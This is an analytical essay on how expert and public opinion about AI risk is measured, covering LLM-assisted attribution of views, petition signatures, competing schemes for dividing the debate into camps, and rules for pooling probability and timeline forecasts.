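Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) used a language model with less guesswork in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they invited. Participants answered questions on the subject, knew they were part of a study, and could review their quotes before publication. Claude then read each anonymised transcript separately and identified the person's position on set questions, with "unsure" as an option.

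Of the 25 participants, 20 had a clear position on whether companies would keep AI systems that can do AI research for internal use. Ten expected companies to keep them internal, four expected a public release, and six gave a mixed answer. If Field and colleagues had made Claude pick a side for the other five, the share expecting internal use could have been anywhere from 40% to 60% of the full group, depending on Claude's guesses. The AI opinions board, by contrast, has no "unsure" option for people like Altman.

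Most measured error rates relevant to this kind of work come from related tasks. *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could name the author of a quotation. Even strong models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet were right only about a quarter of the time, and accuracy was lowest for quotations from Black women. This is a good reason not to let a model supply quotations from memory, but it is weaker evidence about a model that reads a named speaker's transcript, or about YouCongress, where people can open the source.

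Models also make mistakes when they are given the text. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) describes an audit of 280 cases in which at least one of three models detected hostility to solidarity with migrants and the human label was different. For two of the models, misattribution explained between 85% and 94% of the audited cases involving the Greens and the Left. These percentages cover only disagreements with human coders, so they don't measure the models' overall error rate. But they suggest that models' errors can be systematic, which would shift a whole party's position on a chart instead of adding random noise.

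*Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) found that models answering questions about documents turned tentative statements into definite ones and presented one senator's opinion about TikTok as an undisputed fact. A model that does this with AI risk could turn "there is some chance" into a firm prediction. Replacing the model can also change the findings. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) used labels from different models to repeat an analysis of whom news reports credited or blamed for economic news, and the estimates varied widely.

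Sarcasm also leads to errors. In an exploratory project, two fellows used GPT-5 to compare posts about AI on Bluesky and Truth Social, and acknowledged that some posts cited as evidence meant the opposite of what GPT-5 had inferred. One of them also had AI estimate the p(doom) of prominent Twitter users from their posts. This method could attribute hundreds of positions in an afternoon, far more than an editor could check against the original posts.

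### Signatures without a denominator

Signing a statement is a deliberate act, so Hinton's signature shows that he endorses the 2023 sentence about extinction. But the list of signatories can't show how widespread that view is. For example, the same 350 names could be half of the researchers asked, if the organisers contacted 700, or fewer than 2%, if they contacted 20,000.

Opponents of a statement also cannot sign against it, so a petition records only its supporters. Even a survey with a 15% response rate includes answers from respondents who disagree. Signatures are good evidence that a concern has serious supporters, which was useful to establish in 2023, when many people still regarded extinction from AI as a fringe worry.

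*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* uses the list to support a stronger claim, that there is a "broad consensus in the field" that misaligned AI is a significant threat in need of action. It cites the hundreds of signatures and the AI Impacts finding that 38% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, though 38% is a large minority rather than a consensus. A better figure for the claim would have been the 70% in the same survey who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, because that question measured support for action and also recorded opposition.

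Organisers also decide how to describe the signatories. The Center for AI Safety divides its list into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". It lists Fridman, who is better known for his podcast, in the first group as a research scientist at MIT, and the astronomer Martin Rees in the second. Both classifications are defensible, but anyone who counts the AI scientists relies on the organisers' definition.

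The 2025 statement on superintelligence calls for a ban on developing it until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* lists signatories including Prince Harry, the conservative commentator Glenn Beck and the former national security adviser Susan Rice. Such a list shows that a ban appeals to people with very different politics, but it gives little information about what AI researchers believe. The signatories may also fear different things, such as extinction, unemployment or an insult to human dignity.

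Someone could sign the 2023 statement and refuse to sign this one because they take the danger seriously but think a ban would fail or would help less careful developers. So if fewer AI researchers signed in 2025, that would not show that they had become less worried. Transformer also reports that 30% of Americans think nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. The 2025 statement would allow development once its two conditions are met, so people who want a permanent ban might sign it as the best available option, or refuse because the ban could end.

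## How the camps are defined

Commentators on AI often sort people into camps, and the number of camps depends on what they sort by. *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* (Willison, 2024) describes a typical dispute. The journalist Casey Newton had divided the field into people who think AI is fake and people who think it is real and dangerous. Benjamin Riley replied that there were at least nine groups and listed Willison under "Technical AI Skeptics". Willison thought the description fitted, but Riley expected some of the others to resist being called sceptics.

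Newton and Riley relied on their own knowledge of the debate. Other researchers ask many people the same questions and look for groups in the answers. They use a statistical rule for part of the sorting, but someone still has to choose the questions.

### Doomers, worriers and dismissers

One scheme sorts experts into three camps, mainly by how likely they think an AI catastrophe is. Doomers are almost certain of it and often give probabilities above 95%. Worriers think it could happen for any of several reasons, and dismissers think policymakers should ignore the possibility.

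The middle group, the worriers, is so broad that membership indicates very little about a person's probability estimate. Worriers' estimates range from below 0.1% to above 90%, which includes the medians of both the skeptics (0.12%) and the concerned participants (20%) in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week debate. Worriers also disagree about policy. Some want to push ahead with advanced AI because they think researchers need it to learn how to control such systems, and others consider this reckless.

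The dismissers don't all give low probabilities either. Some expect dangerous AI to be very far off or easy to control, but others accept that the problem could be large and reject every proposed solution as worse than the problem. Someone who puts the risk at 10% and opposes all regulation is therefore a worrier if the camps are defined by probability, but a dismisser if they are defined by policy. A few people think an AI takeover would be an acceptable next step in evolution. A probability scale can't represent their view because they disagree about whether the outcome is bad.

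### Tegmark's two sides

In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025), the physicist Max Tegmark divides the community by policy into a Camp A that wants to "race to superintelligence safely" and a Camp B that doesn't want to race. People in Camp A typically think that someone will build superintelligence whatever happens, so their own company or country should do it first. Tegmark says Camp A tends to favour voluntary commitments, while Camp B tends to favour binding safety standards like those for medicines.

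Both camps signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Tegmark argues that the 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence separates them. He says he offered it to the chief executives of all the US frontier AI companies, and none of them signed. But refusing to sign is a poor test of which camp someone is in. Tegmark also mentions an employee of a leading company who agreed with the statement but feared the professional consequences of signing.

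The replies on LessWrong include other people who are hard to place. One had signed in 2023 and liked the first clause of the 2025 statement, but objected to making the decision depend on public support. Another wanted thoughtful regulation but thought a ban on something undefined would drive development into secrecy. A third wanted governments to seek global coordination while preparing for a rushed race, and thought a relatively responsible developer shouldn't stop on its own. That person agrees with Camp B about the goal and with Camp A about what a company should do in the meantime.

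One commenter defended the division, saying that Tegmark's post and the 2025 statement break up an alliance between people who want to prevent superintelligence, at least for now, and people who don't. The two groups' aims could lead to very different results, which is a good reason to ask people directly about a ban. But in another exchange under the post, a critic replied that two incompatible strategies don't prove that there are two groups "in other important senses". The critic saw confused people who differed on one policy and could still change their minds. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* also calls Tegmark's framing counterproductive, though it proposes another division into two.

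People then applied the labels to others. Someone who reposted Tegmark's text on the Effective Altruism Forum concluded "with dismay" that most of effective altruism, or at least most of its money and influence, was in Camp A.

### A line with 21 steps

A small poll of the same community gives a different impression. In *Polls on De/Accelerating AI* (August 2025), Denkenberger noted that people at each end of the debate were accusing effective altruists of being at the other end. Denkenberger asked forum readers to place themselves on a 21-step scale, from subsidising superintelligence everywhere (step 1) to never building AGI (step 21).

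| Position | Share of 39 votes |
|---|---|
| Never build AGI | 13% |
| Pause now in some form | 26% |
| Pause after a particular event or threshold | 21% |
| Some other regulation | 31% |
| Neutral | 5% |
| Accelerate AI in a safer US lab | 5% |

About 15 of the 39 voters wanted an immediate pause or no AGI at all, and only two wanted to speed up. As Denkenberger warned, 39 volunteers can't represent the whole movement. Their votes also don't measure where the movement's money goes, which was the repost's main complaint.

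A second poll on personal conduct drew 27 votes, and at least two-thirds of respondents considered it acceptable to work at an AI lab in some role. A person can consistently support a pause and take a job at a lab if the job is in safety, or if they think one employee's resignation would change nothing. Someone who does both does not fit easily into either of Tegmark's two camps.

Denkenberger doubted that the 21 steps could form a sensible order for everyone, and suggested that voters average their views to find their place. But averaging can put voters on a step they oppose. For example, someone might support a ban on AI agents (step 13) and a pause if unemployment soars (step 17), but fear that a few people will end up controlling AI. Their average is step 15, which restricts access to AI to a few people.

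The steps differ in strictness, but some also depend on a future event, such as a disaster, and others on whether every country takes part. Someone who fears extinction but not unemployment could support a worldwide pause now (step 18) and reject a pause triggered by job losses (step 17).

In a version for LessWrong, *Poll on De/Accelerating AI*, readers voted on each step separately, and the post describes the steps as only "approximately ordered". Separate votes make it possible to test the order. If the steps form one line, the steps each person approves of should be consecutive. Checking this requires each voter's full set of answers, because the totals for each step don't show which combinations people chose.

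### Tribes with conferences and funders

Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* defines tribes by social ties as well as beliefs. Members of a tribe see AI as more than a new product or a day job, share core assumptions about it, feel camaraderie, and have some infrastructure in common, such as events, funders or online forums. Justen wrote the guide as a talk for journalists. He discloses that his employer receives funding from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which the guide identifies as the main funder of one of the tribes.

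The AI safety camp grew out of LessWrong and effective altruism. Its members disagree sharply about Anthropic, which some regard as hypocritical and others as the cautious company that might avert disaster. A second camp began with research on bias and fairness and has merged into a broader left-leaning opposition to AI. The "Tech Right" wants rapid development with little regulation, and has absorbed much of an earlier online movement called effective accelerationism. Donald Trump's populist base distrusts large technology companies and worries about jobs, children and religious values.

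Justen's criterion leaves out many of the people whose opinions surveys measure. Academic computer scientists don't count as a tribe because they lack a shared, passionate ideology about AI's future. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have an influential theory that AI is a "normal technology", comparable to electricity, but its supporters don't count because nobody holds conferences or lobbies for it. "China hawks" don't qualify either, since people use the goal of beating China to justify opposite policies. A list of tribes is therefore a better guide to which groups are organised than to how common each opinion is.

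Alliances between tribes also change with the issue. In July 2025, Steve Bannon and Elizabeth Warren both opposed a bill to stop US states from regulating AI, and the Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1. *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public* explains such pairings by dividing people into doomers, boosters and realists. In a public debate, Yoshua Bengio and Tegmark argued that AI poses an existential threat, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't. The post classes Bengio and Tegmark as doomers, LeCun as a booster and Mitchell as a realist. It says LeCun and Mitchell were on the same side only because of the question, so the audience could easily have concluded that there were only two camps.

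### AI ethics against AI alignment

The best-known division is between people who worry about harms AI already causes and people who worry about losing control of future systems. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) calls this a false binary and labels the two stereotypes Ethics and Alignment. The stereotypical member of the Ethics camp cares about bias, inequality and the treatment of workers, considers the problems social, and thinks companies exaggerate what AI can do. The stereotypical member of the Alignment camp cares about extinction, considers the problems technical, and believes the excitement about AI is justified.

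This division appears to be based on time, which doesn't separate the concerns well. According to the paper, "near term" is inaccurate because discrimination will remain a problem for the foreseeable future, and "long term" is inaccurate because loss of control could cause serious harm within a decade. Other labels have similar faults. For example, using "safety" only for extinction risk implies that a biased system is safe for the people it discriminates against.

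The paper mainly argues that people disagree about many separate issues. It lists seven, including whether AI could cause extinction, whether it will soon do most economically useful work, whether intelligence can be measured, and whether talk of existential risk benefits AI companies. Even with only yes-or-no answers, seven issues allow 128 combinations of views, and the two stereotypes describe only two of them. The paper cites the economist Tyler Cowen as someone whose mix of views fits neither stereotype. It also notes that each side includes people from the political left and right.

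People may not hold all 128 possible combinations of positions. The paper accepts that positions on the seven issues may be correlated, and if the correlation is strong enough, two labels could still describe most people quite well. It gives no figures on how strong the correlation is.

The paper itself describes real differences between the two communities, and these are the best argument for keeping the distinction. People in Alignment generally think that uncontrollable AI agents will eventually be possible, while people in Ethics consider the chance negligible for the foreseeable future. Disputes about funding, regulation and urgency follow from that disagreement. The communities also have different academic roots and norms of conversation, and many of their members have had little contact with each other. When people from Alignment went to ethics conferences and asked why others dismissed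 the risk, some of the people they asked felt interrogated.

Ignoring the division can also bias a survey. Margaret Mitchell's complaint that AI Impacts left out the main AI ethics conferences makes sense only if people there think differently from those surveyed. Organisers who know about the two communities can invite both and measure how far they disagree instead of assuming it. The paper's warning applies more to labelling individuals. It argues that once people see themselves as members of opposing groups, fewer of them hold the mixed views that help each side understand the other, and the stereotype can become self-fulfilling.

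### Field's survey of 111 experts

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to identify the camps from data. Field started with Vael Gates's interviews of 97 AI researchers in early 2022, nearly all chosen from people who had submitted papers to two machine learning conferences. Gates presented arguments for existential risk and recorded the responses. Field had Claude extract the main objections and counterarguments from 42 of the transcripts and turned the nine most prominent objections into survey statements.

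Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses (about 10%). Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS. Most of the AI safety researchers who took part came from a fellowship in Cambridge that also funded the study. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Agree | Mean, safety researchers | Mean, academics | Mean, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
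| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have welfare we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
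| Advanced AIs will develop self-preservation drives | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

(The abstract gives the last figure as 78%.)

Field concludes that experts "cluster into two viewpoints". People who see AI as a "controllable tool" tend to think that it will have no goals of its own, that we can switch it off, and that others overstate the risks. People who see it as an "uncontrollable agent" expect it to have a drive to preserve itself and think researchers should be concerned.

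The evidence for the two viewpoints is a network diagram of five of the nine statements. Field chose these five because they had the strongest correlations. A line joins two statements if their correlation is at least 0.25 and unlikely to be due to chance. A correlation of 0.25 is modest, since one answer accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. The diagram groups statements rather than people, and Field never assigned respondents to the two viewpoints, so there is no count of how many people hold each one.

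Many people seem to hold parts of both viewpoints. If 77% think researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% think such risks are overstated, at least 77 + 43 − 100 = 20% must think both. Someone can consistently believe that a danger deserves serious research and that the public discussion exaggerates it. Safety researchers scored only slightly higher than academics and people in industry on self-preservation drives, one of the two beliefs that define the "agent" viewpoint.

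The safety researchers' averages also appear to come from only seven raters, since every figure in their column is a multiple of one-seventh, to within rounding.

### Unfamiliar or unconvinced?

Field also asked how well respondents knew certain terms. Those least familiar with AI safety concepts tended to be the least concerned. Of those who knew "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Of those who knew "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on, 29% thought future AIs would be mere tools, compared with 41% of the rest.

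Of the respondents, 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, 16% knew a little about it, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. The abstract's statement that only 21% had heard of it therefore exaggerates the lack of knowledge. People can also know an idea without knowing its technical name, and about half of the respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge.

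Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. But worry about AI may have led people to the research, as it may have for the AI Impacts respondents who had thought most about the subject. The correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and thinking the risks overstated was only −0.23, and the few safety researchers could account for much of it. If nearly all of them knew the term well, the correlation would be roughly −0.2 even if familiarity made no difference among everyone else.

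The survey included an experiment that could have helped settle this. Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short texts, then asked them to rate the statements again. Three texts warned about the dangers of technology, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. It also tested only a few minutes' reading, which is a weak substitute for knowing a field.

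### One smooth scale, the same correlations

Correlations like Field's can appear in a population with no camps. In two hypothetical populations of 16 people, each person has an underlying level of worry about AI from 1 to 5.

| Level of worry | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the smooth population | 1 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| People in the population with two camps | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

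Everyone rates several statements on a scale from 0 to 6. On statements that AI is dangerous, each answer is equally likely to be one point above or one point below the person's level of worry. On statements that AI is a harmless tool, the scale is reversed, so an answer of 5 becomes 1.

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Both populations have a mean worry of 3. In the smooth one, the variance is (1 × 4 + 4 × 1 + 6 × 0 + 4 × 1 + 1 × 4) / 16 = 1. In the other, everyone is one point from the mean, so the variance is also 1. The random part of each answer adds another 1. The expected correlation between two statements about danger is

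variance of worry / (variance of worry + variance of the random part) = 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5

The correlation between two statements of the same kind is 0.5 in both populations, and the correlation between a danger statement and a tool statement is −0.5 in both. A diagram like Field's would therefore show the same two blocks for each population, one of "agent" beliefs and one of "tool" beliefs. Yet in the smooth population, the most common level of worry is exactly in the middle. A grouping program might not reveal this difference, because some programs, such as the one in Polis, always produce at least two groups and would split the smooth population as well.

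### What would show that camps exist

If the camps are real, there should be fewer people in the middle of the distribution than on either side. Answers to a single question may not show this gap. In the two-camp population, people with a worry level of 2 answer 1 or 3, and people at 4 answer 3 or 5, so half of all answers are expected to be 3 even though nobody's worry level is 3. Averaging each person's answers over many statements, after reversing the tool statements, removes most of the random variation. The averages then gather around 2 and 4 in the two-camp population and around 3 in the smooth one. Field could check for the gap by plotting this average for each respondent.

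The groups should also stay much the same when the data change slightly. A researcher can remove a tenth of the respondents at random, form the groups again, and count how often two people who shared a group still do. Repeating this many times shows whether the groups depend on a few individuals. In the smooth population, the six people in the middle would keep switching groups. Leaving out one statement at a time shows whether a single statement creates the division. For Field's survey, the obvious check is to leave out the safety researchers.

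A much larger survey shows how unstable groups can be. In *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, Bao (2022) sorted 2,199 US-based AI scientists by how likely they thought various benefits and risks were. The benefits included a stronger economy and better health, and the risks included job losses and threats to liberty. Bao used latent class analysis, which assumes that a population consists of hidden classes, each with its own probability of giving each answer. The software estimates the classes that best fit the data, and a score that penalises extra classes helps the researcher choose how many to keep.

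Bao chose five classes. Three years later, Bao and two colleagues published a second analysis, summarised by O'Donovan and colleagues, of the same survey. Some classes were very different in size from those in the first analysis.

| Class | Expected benefits and risks | 2022 analysis | 2025 analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | High benefits, high risks | 41% | 40.9% |
| Positive | High benefits, low risks | 23% | 20.6% |
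| Sceptical | Low benefits, high risks | 21% | 9.5% |
| Ambiguous | Medium benefits, medium risks | 9% | 28.8% |
| Indifferent | Low benefits, low risks | 6% | 0.2% |

The share of AI scientists classed as sceptics fell from 21% to 9.5% and the ambiguous share tripled without any new survey, so the difference must come from how the researchers selected and analysed the answers. They may have classified scientists and the public together, as Bao had proposed for future work, which would change where the boundaries between the camps fall.

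The ambivalent class stayed almost the same size. The result behind it, that scientists' views of risks and benefits were almost unrelated in the 2022 analysis, is more robust than the list of classes. It means that a single line from "for AI" to "against AI" can't describe those views. None of the risks was existential, so these classes aren't camps in the debate about extinction. Finding five classes also doesn't prove that there are five kinds of scientist. Latent class analysis can divide smoothly varying opinions into several slices, and the ambiguous class, with medium scores on both risks and benefits, could easily be one.

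Groups that exist outside one dataset should also appear in a new sample. To test this, researchers would need to ask the same questions and set the rule for assigning people to groups before collecting the new answers. Studies of the US public have only partly done this. Bao, Krause and colleagues, in *Whose AI?*, found five classes among 2,700 adults surveyed in 2020. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) found four among 5,255 adults surveyed in 2024. Opinions may have changed after the release of ChatGPT, but the newer study also used different measures, including distrust and views on AI in driving, so it can't confirm or refute the earlier classes.

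Studies also use the same name for different camps. Bao, Krause and colleagues use "ambivalent" for people who expect both large benefits and large risks, but the "AI Ambivalent" class in the 2026 study is the least concerned about AI. That class also rated driving problems in its community as less severe than any other class did, which suggests that the classes partly reflect how seriously people take dangers in general, not only what they think about AI.

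## How people and camps are weighted

Whoever produces a headline figure must decide how much each camp and each respondent counts, even if everyone agrees on where the camps lie. If every respondent counts once, the rule for combining answers still matters, because one extreme answer has far more influence under some rules than under others.

### Four rules for the same five answers

If five experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 90%, the median is 5% and the mean is 23.2%.

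A trimmed mean leaves out the most extreme answers at each end. Dropping the lowest and highest answers gives a trimmed mean of (1 + 5 + 20) / 3, or 8.7%.

The fourth rule, the geometric mean of odds, starts by converting each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p). A probability of 20%, for example, becomes 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. The next step is to multiply all n odds together and take the nth root:

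combined odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

The five odds are about 0.001, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.25 and 9. Their product is about 0.0000012, and its fifth root is 0.065. Converting back to a probability gives 0.065 / 1.065, or 6.1%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same result, so forecasters also call this rule averaging log-odds.

| Rule | Original answers | Lowest answer 0.0001%, not 0.1% | Highest answer 99%, not 90% |
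|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Trimmed mean | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| Mean | 23.2% | 23.2% | 25.0% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 6.1% | 1.6% | 9.6% |

### When each rule is right

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out when each rule gives the correct probability. The mean is correct when exactly one of several alternatives applies and nobody knows which. If each of the five experts is equally likely to be the one who understands AI risk, the chance of a catastrophe is the mean of their estimates, 23.2%. The expert who said 90% accounts for 18 of those points.

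The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the mean on similar grounds. It adds that an unreliable source can't move the mean far, because every answer lies between 0% and 100%. One of five experts can shift it by at most 20 points. Under the geometric mean of odds, a single answer of 0% makes the result 0%, unless another expert answers 100%.

A commenter objected to taking the mean, using a lottery as an example. If nine people put the chance of winning at 1 in 100 million and a tenth puts it at 1 in 10, the mean is about 1 in 100, which makes the ticket look like a bargain. A reply gave an example with similar numbers in which the tenth person is right. Nine people estimate the chance of catching a virus with a certain genetic sequence from the sequence's length alone, while the tenth looks the sequence up and finds it in every known variant of the Covid virus. The median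 works well for the lottery but badly for the virus. An expert who puts AI risk at 90% could be like the tenth person in either example, and the five percentages aren't enough to tell which.

The mean also keeps probabilities consistent. In the post's example, exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. The mean is 33.3% for each event, which adds up to 100%. The geometric mean of odds is 32.5% for each, or about 97% in total, and the median is 25% for each, or 75% in total. This matters when a survey asks respondents to divide 100% among several outcomes, as AI Impacts did with five. An analyst can rescale the figures to add up to 100%, but then the probability of one event depends on whether anyone asked about the others.

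The argument for the geometric mean of odds is that it gives due weight to very low answers, as *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) points out. An expert who says 0.0001% instead of 0.1% claims to know much more, but the difference barely changes the arithmetic mean. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) warns that the geometric mean of odds is advisable only if extreme answers should be taken at face value. Answers about AI risk may not meet that condition. In Karger's experiment, examples of rare events and a different answer format lowered estimates by a factor of almost a million, so people seem to have trouble distinguishing between the very small probabilities to which this rule is most sensitive.

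All four rules produce a figure between the lowest and highest answers, but the right figure can lie outside that range. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, imagine a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed one. Someone picks a coin at random, and two forecasters each see it land heads once and say there is a two-in-three chance that it is the two-headed coin. The right combined answer is still two in three if they saw the same flip, but four in five if they saw separate flips. Many AI experts have probably read the same arguments, which makes their answers more like two reports of one flip, but nobody has measured the overlap.

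When forecasters hold separate pieces of evidence, researchers sometimes "extremize" the combined figure, or push it closer to 0% or 100%. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) applied this kind of adjustment to the forecasts of over 1,300 experts about 69 geopolitical events, and it outperformed several widely used rules for combining forecasts. Researchers can set the strength of the adjustment by checking past forecasts against outcomes. Squaring the combined odds in the example would lower the estimate from 6.1% to 0.4%, but researchers have no record of past AI catastrophes with which to check whether that is too much.

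Other tests favour the median slightly or find little difference. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) found that the median generally beat the mean in tournament data with thirty forecasts per question. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) combined ten AI forecasts per question and compared the rules by Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and the median scored 0.1138, the mean 0.1140 and the trimmed mean 0.1142.

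These results are a weak guide to extinction forecasts. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 1% adds 0.0001 to the Brier total and a forecast of 0.1% adds 0.000001, so the score hardly separates forecasts that differ tenfold. A survey on AI risk can easily report both the median, which describes the typical respondent well, and the mean, which is better for someone who wants to give every respondent's view some chance of being right.

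### How AI Impacts averages curves

Forecasts of dates need an extra step because each respondent gives three points instead of one probability. Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution, a curve defined by two numbers with a long tail into the future, to each person's points. They then take the mean of all respondents' probabilities for each year. The headline date is the year in which this mean reaches 50%, which is 2047 for high-level machine intelligence.

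Suppose one researcher gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, 50% by 2035 and 90% by 2045, and another gives it 10% by 2060, 50% by 2100 and 90% by 2200. In 2045 the first forecast is 90% and the second is below 10%, so their mean is just under 50%. By 2060 the mean is at least 50%. The headline date, when the mean reaches 50%, therefore falls between 2045 and 2060, when the first researcher thinks the milestone has almost certainly arrived and the second thinks it almost certainly hasn't.

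Averaging the dates themselves would be worse. Adamczewski reports that, among respondents who gave years for full automation of labor, the median answer for a 50% chance was 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000 years because a few people gave enormous numbers. Averaging the ends of people's ranges can produce a range that none of them considers likely. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, give the example of one expert who is 90% sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 1, and another who is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11. The averaged range is 5 to 6.

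Adamczewski reanalysed the AI Impacts data to see how much the method mattered. A gamma curve can't always pass through three points. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Even so, curves that matched every point exactly produced almost the same combined forecast. Replacing the mean with the median had a larger effect, lowering the combined probability in the earlier years and raising it in the later ones. Adamczewski used the median but had very low confidence that it was an improvement. The geometric mean of odds was unusable, because in nearly every year many of the curves were practically at 0% or 100%.

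Survey questions need weights too. AI Impacts gives equal weight to people who answered with years and people who answered with probabilities, because Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate. They report separate forecasts for tasks and occupations, but Adamczewski found that of seven academic works that cited either date, six gave only the earlier one, for tasks, and the seventh gave both. Adamczewski weighted the two questions equally and got a 50% chance by 2073. Combining them prevents people from picking the date they prefer, but it hides the 69-year gap between the two answers.

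### Weighting people by their accuracy

Another approach is to give more weight to people who have proved good at judging uncertainty. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) explains how Roger Cooke's method does this. Along with the questions of interest, experts answer calibration questions from their field. They don't know the true answers to these, but the researchers can find them out. For each quantity, the experts typically give a median and a range that they are 90% sure contains the true value.

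The first score, statistical accuracy, measures how well the ranges fit the true values. If seven of an expert's ten ranges miss, the score is close to zero, because honest 90% ranges would miss that often only about once in 110,000 tries. The second score, informativeness, is higher for narrow ranges, since anyone can be right by giving a range too wide to be useful. Each expert's weight is proportional to

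statistical accuracy × informativeness

Experts whose statistical accuracy is below a cutoff get no weight at all.

Early tests of the method conflicted. One found that it beat equal weights in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Colson and Cooke used 80% of the calibration questions to set the weights and the rest to test them, and accuracy weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. By 2020, Cooke and colleagues had extended this test to 49 studies, and accuracy weights did better in 42. The weighted forecasts were much more informative, but their statistical accuracy was slightly lower. The team also shuffled answers at random among panel members. Skill differed far more within the real panels than within the shuffled ones, so some experts do seem to be consistently better than others. Cooke helped to run both favourable tests, but the underlying data are public.

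The method is hard to apply to existential risk because a forecaster can't build up a record on it. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Suppose an observer considers the two figures equally likely to be right, and humanity survives the century. The experts gave survival a 97% chance and the superforecasters 99.62%, so the observer's confidence in the superforecasters should rise from 50% to

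99.62 / (97 + 99.62) = 50.7%

Waiting a century would barely distinguish them, and if humanity died out, nobody would be left to update the weights. Survival would be much stronger evidence against someone who had said 90%. An observer who started out equally confident in that forecaster and one who had said 1% would end up 91% confident in the one who had said 1%.

Organisers could use calibration questions about nearer events, such as benchmark scores or company revenues. But someone who answers those well might not be good at judging whether people can control AI far more capable than themselves. Even in Cooke's studies, researchers usually tested the weights on calibration questions, because they could rarely observe the quantities they wanted to know.

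### Weighting by self-rating and by fame

Self-rated expertise is much easier to collect than a track record. Saeri and colleagues relied on it when they let panellists rate the severity of only the risks they said they knew about, so panellists who didn't claim to know about a risk had zero weight in its rating. In the AI Impacts survey, giving more weight to people who had thought a lot about the subject would raise the estimate, because their median was 9% instead of 5%.

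In *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Burgman, McBride and colleagues tested whether such ratings predict accuracy. In six workshops, 123 specialists in subjects such as medicine and ecology rated their own and one another's expertise, then answered factual questions. Self-ratings closely matched peer ratings, even among near-strangers who had introduced themselves for about a minute. But peer ratings were only weakly correlated with accuracy, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. The group's average answers after discussion were usually at least as accurate as those of its most highly regarded member. Each workshop had at most 25 people and ten questions, so the study could have missed a moderate relationship. Still, it gives little reason to weight people by self-rated expertise.

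Fame is a slightly better guide, at least when measured by citations from fellow specialists. Cooke, ElSaadany and Huang weighted experts on seven nuclear-safety panels by how often the other panellists cited them (*On the Performance of Social Network and Likelihood Based Expert Weighting Schemes*). Citation weights beat equal weights on most panels but always did worse than accuracy weights. On the panel about early health effects, the statistical accuracy score was 0.002 with citation weights, 0.09 with equal weights and 0.39 with accuracy weights.

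Fame is a looser measure than citations, and it often determines weight unintentionally. On the board of attributed positions about extinction, one icon stands for the AI Impacts survey and another for Ursula von der Leyen, so a reader who counts icons gives her as much weight as the survey's 1,321 researchers. Delegated voting can also give famous people more weight if many users choose the same well-known delegate.

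### A headcount or equal weight for each camp

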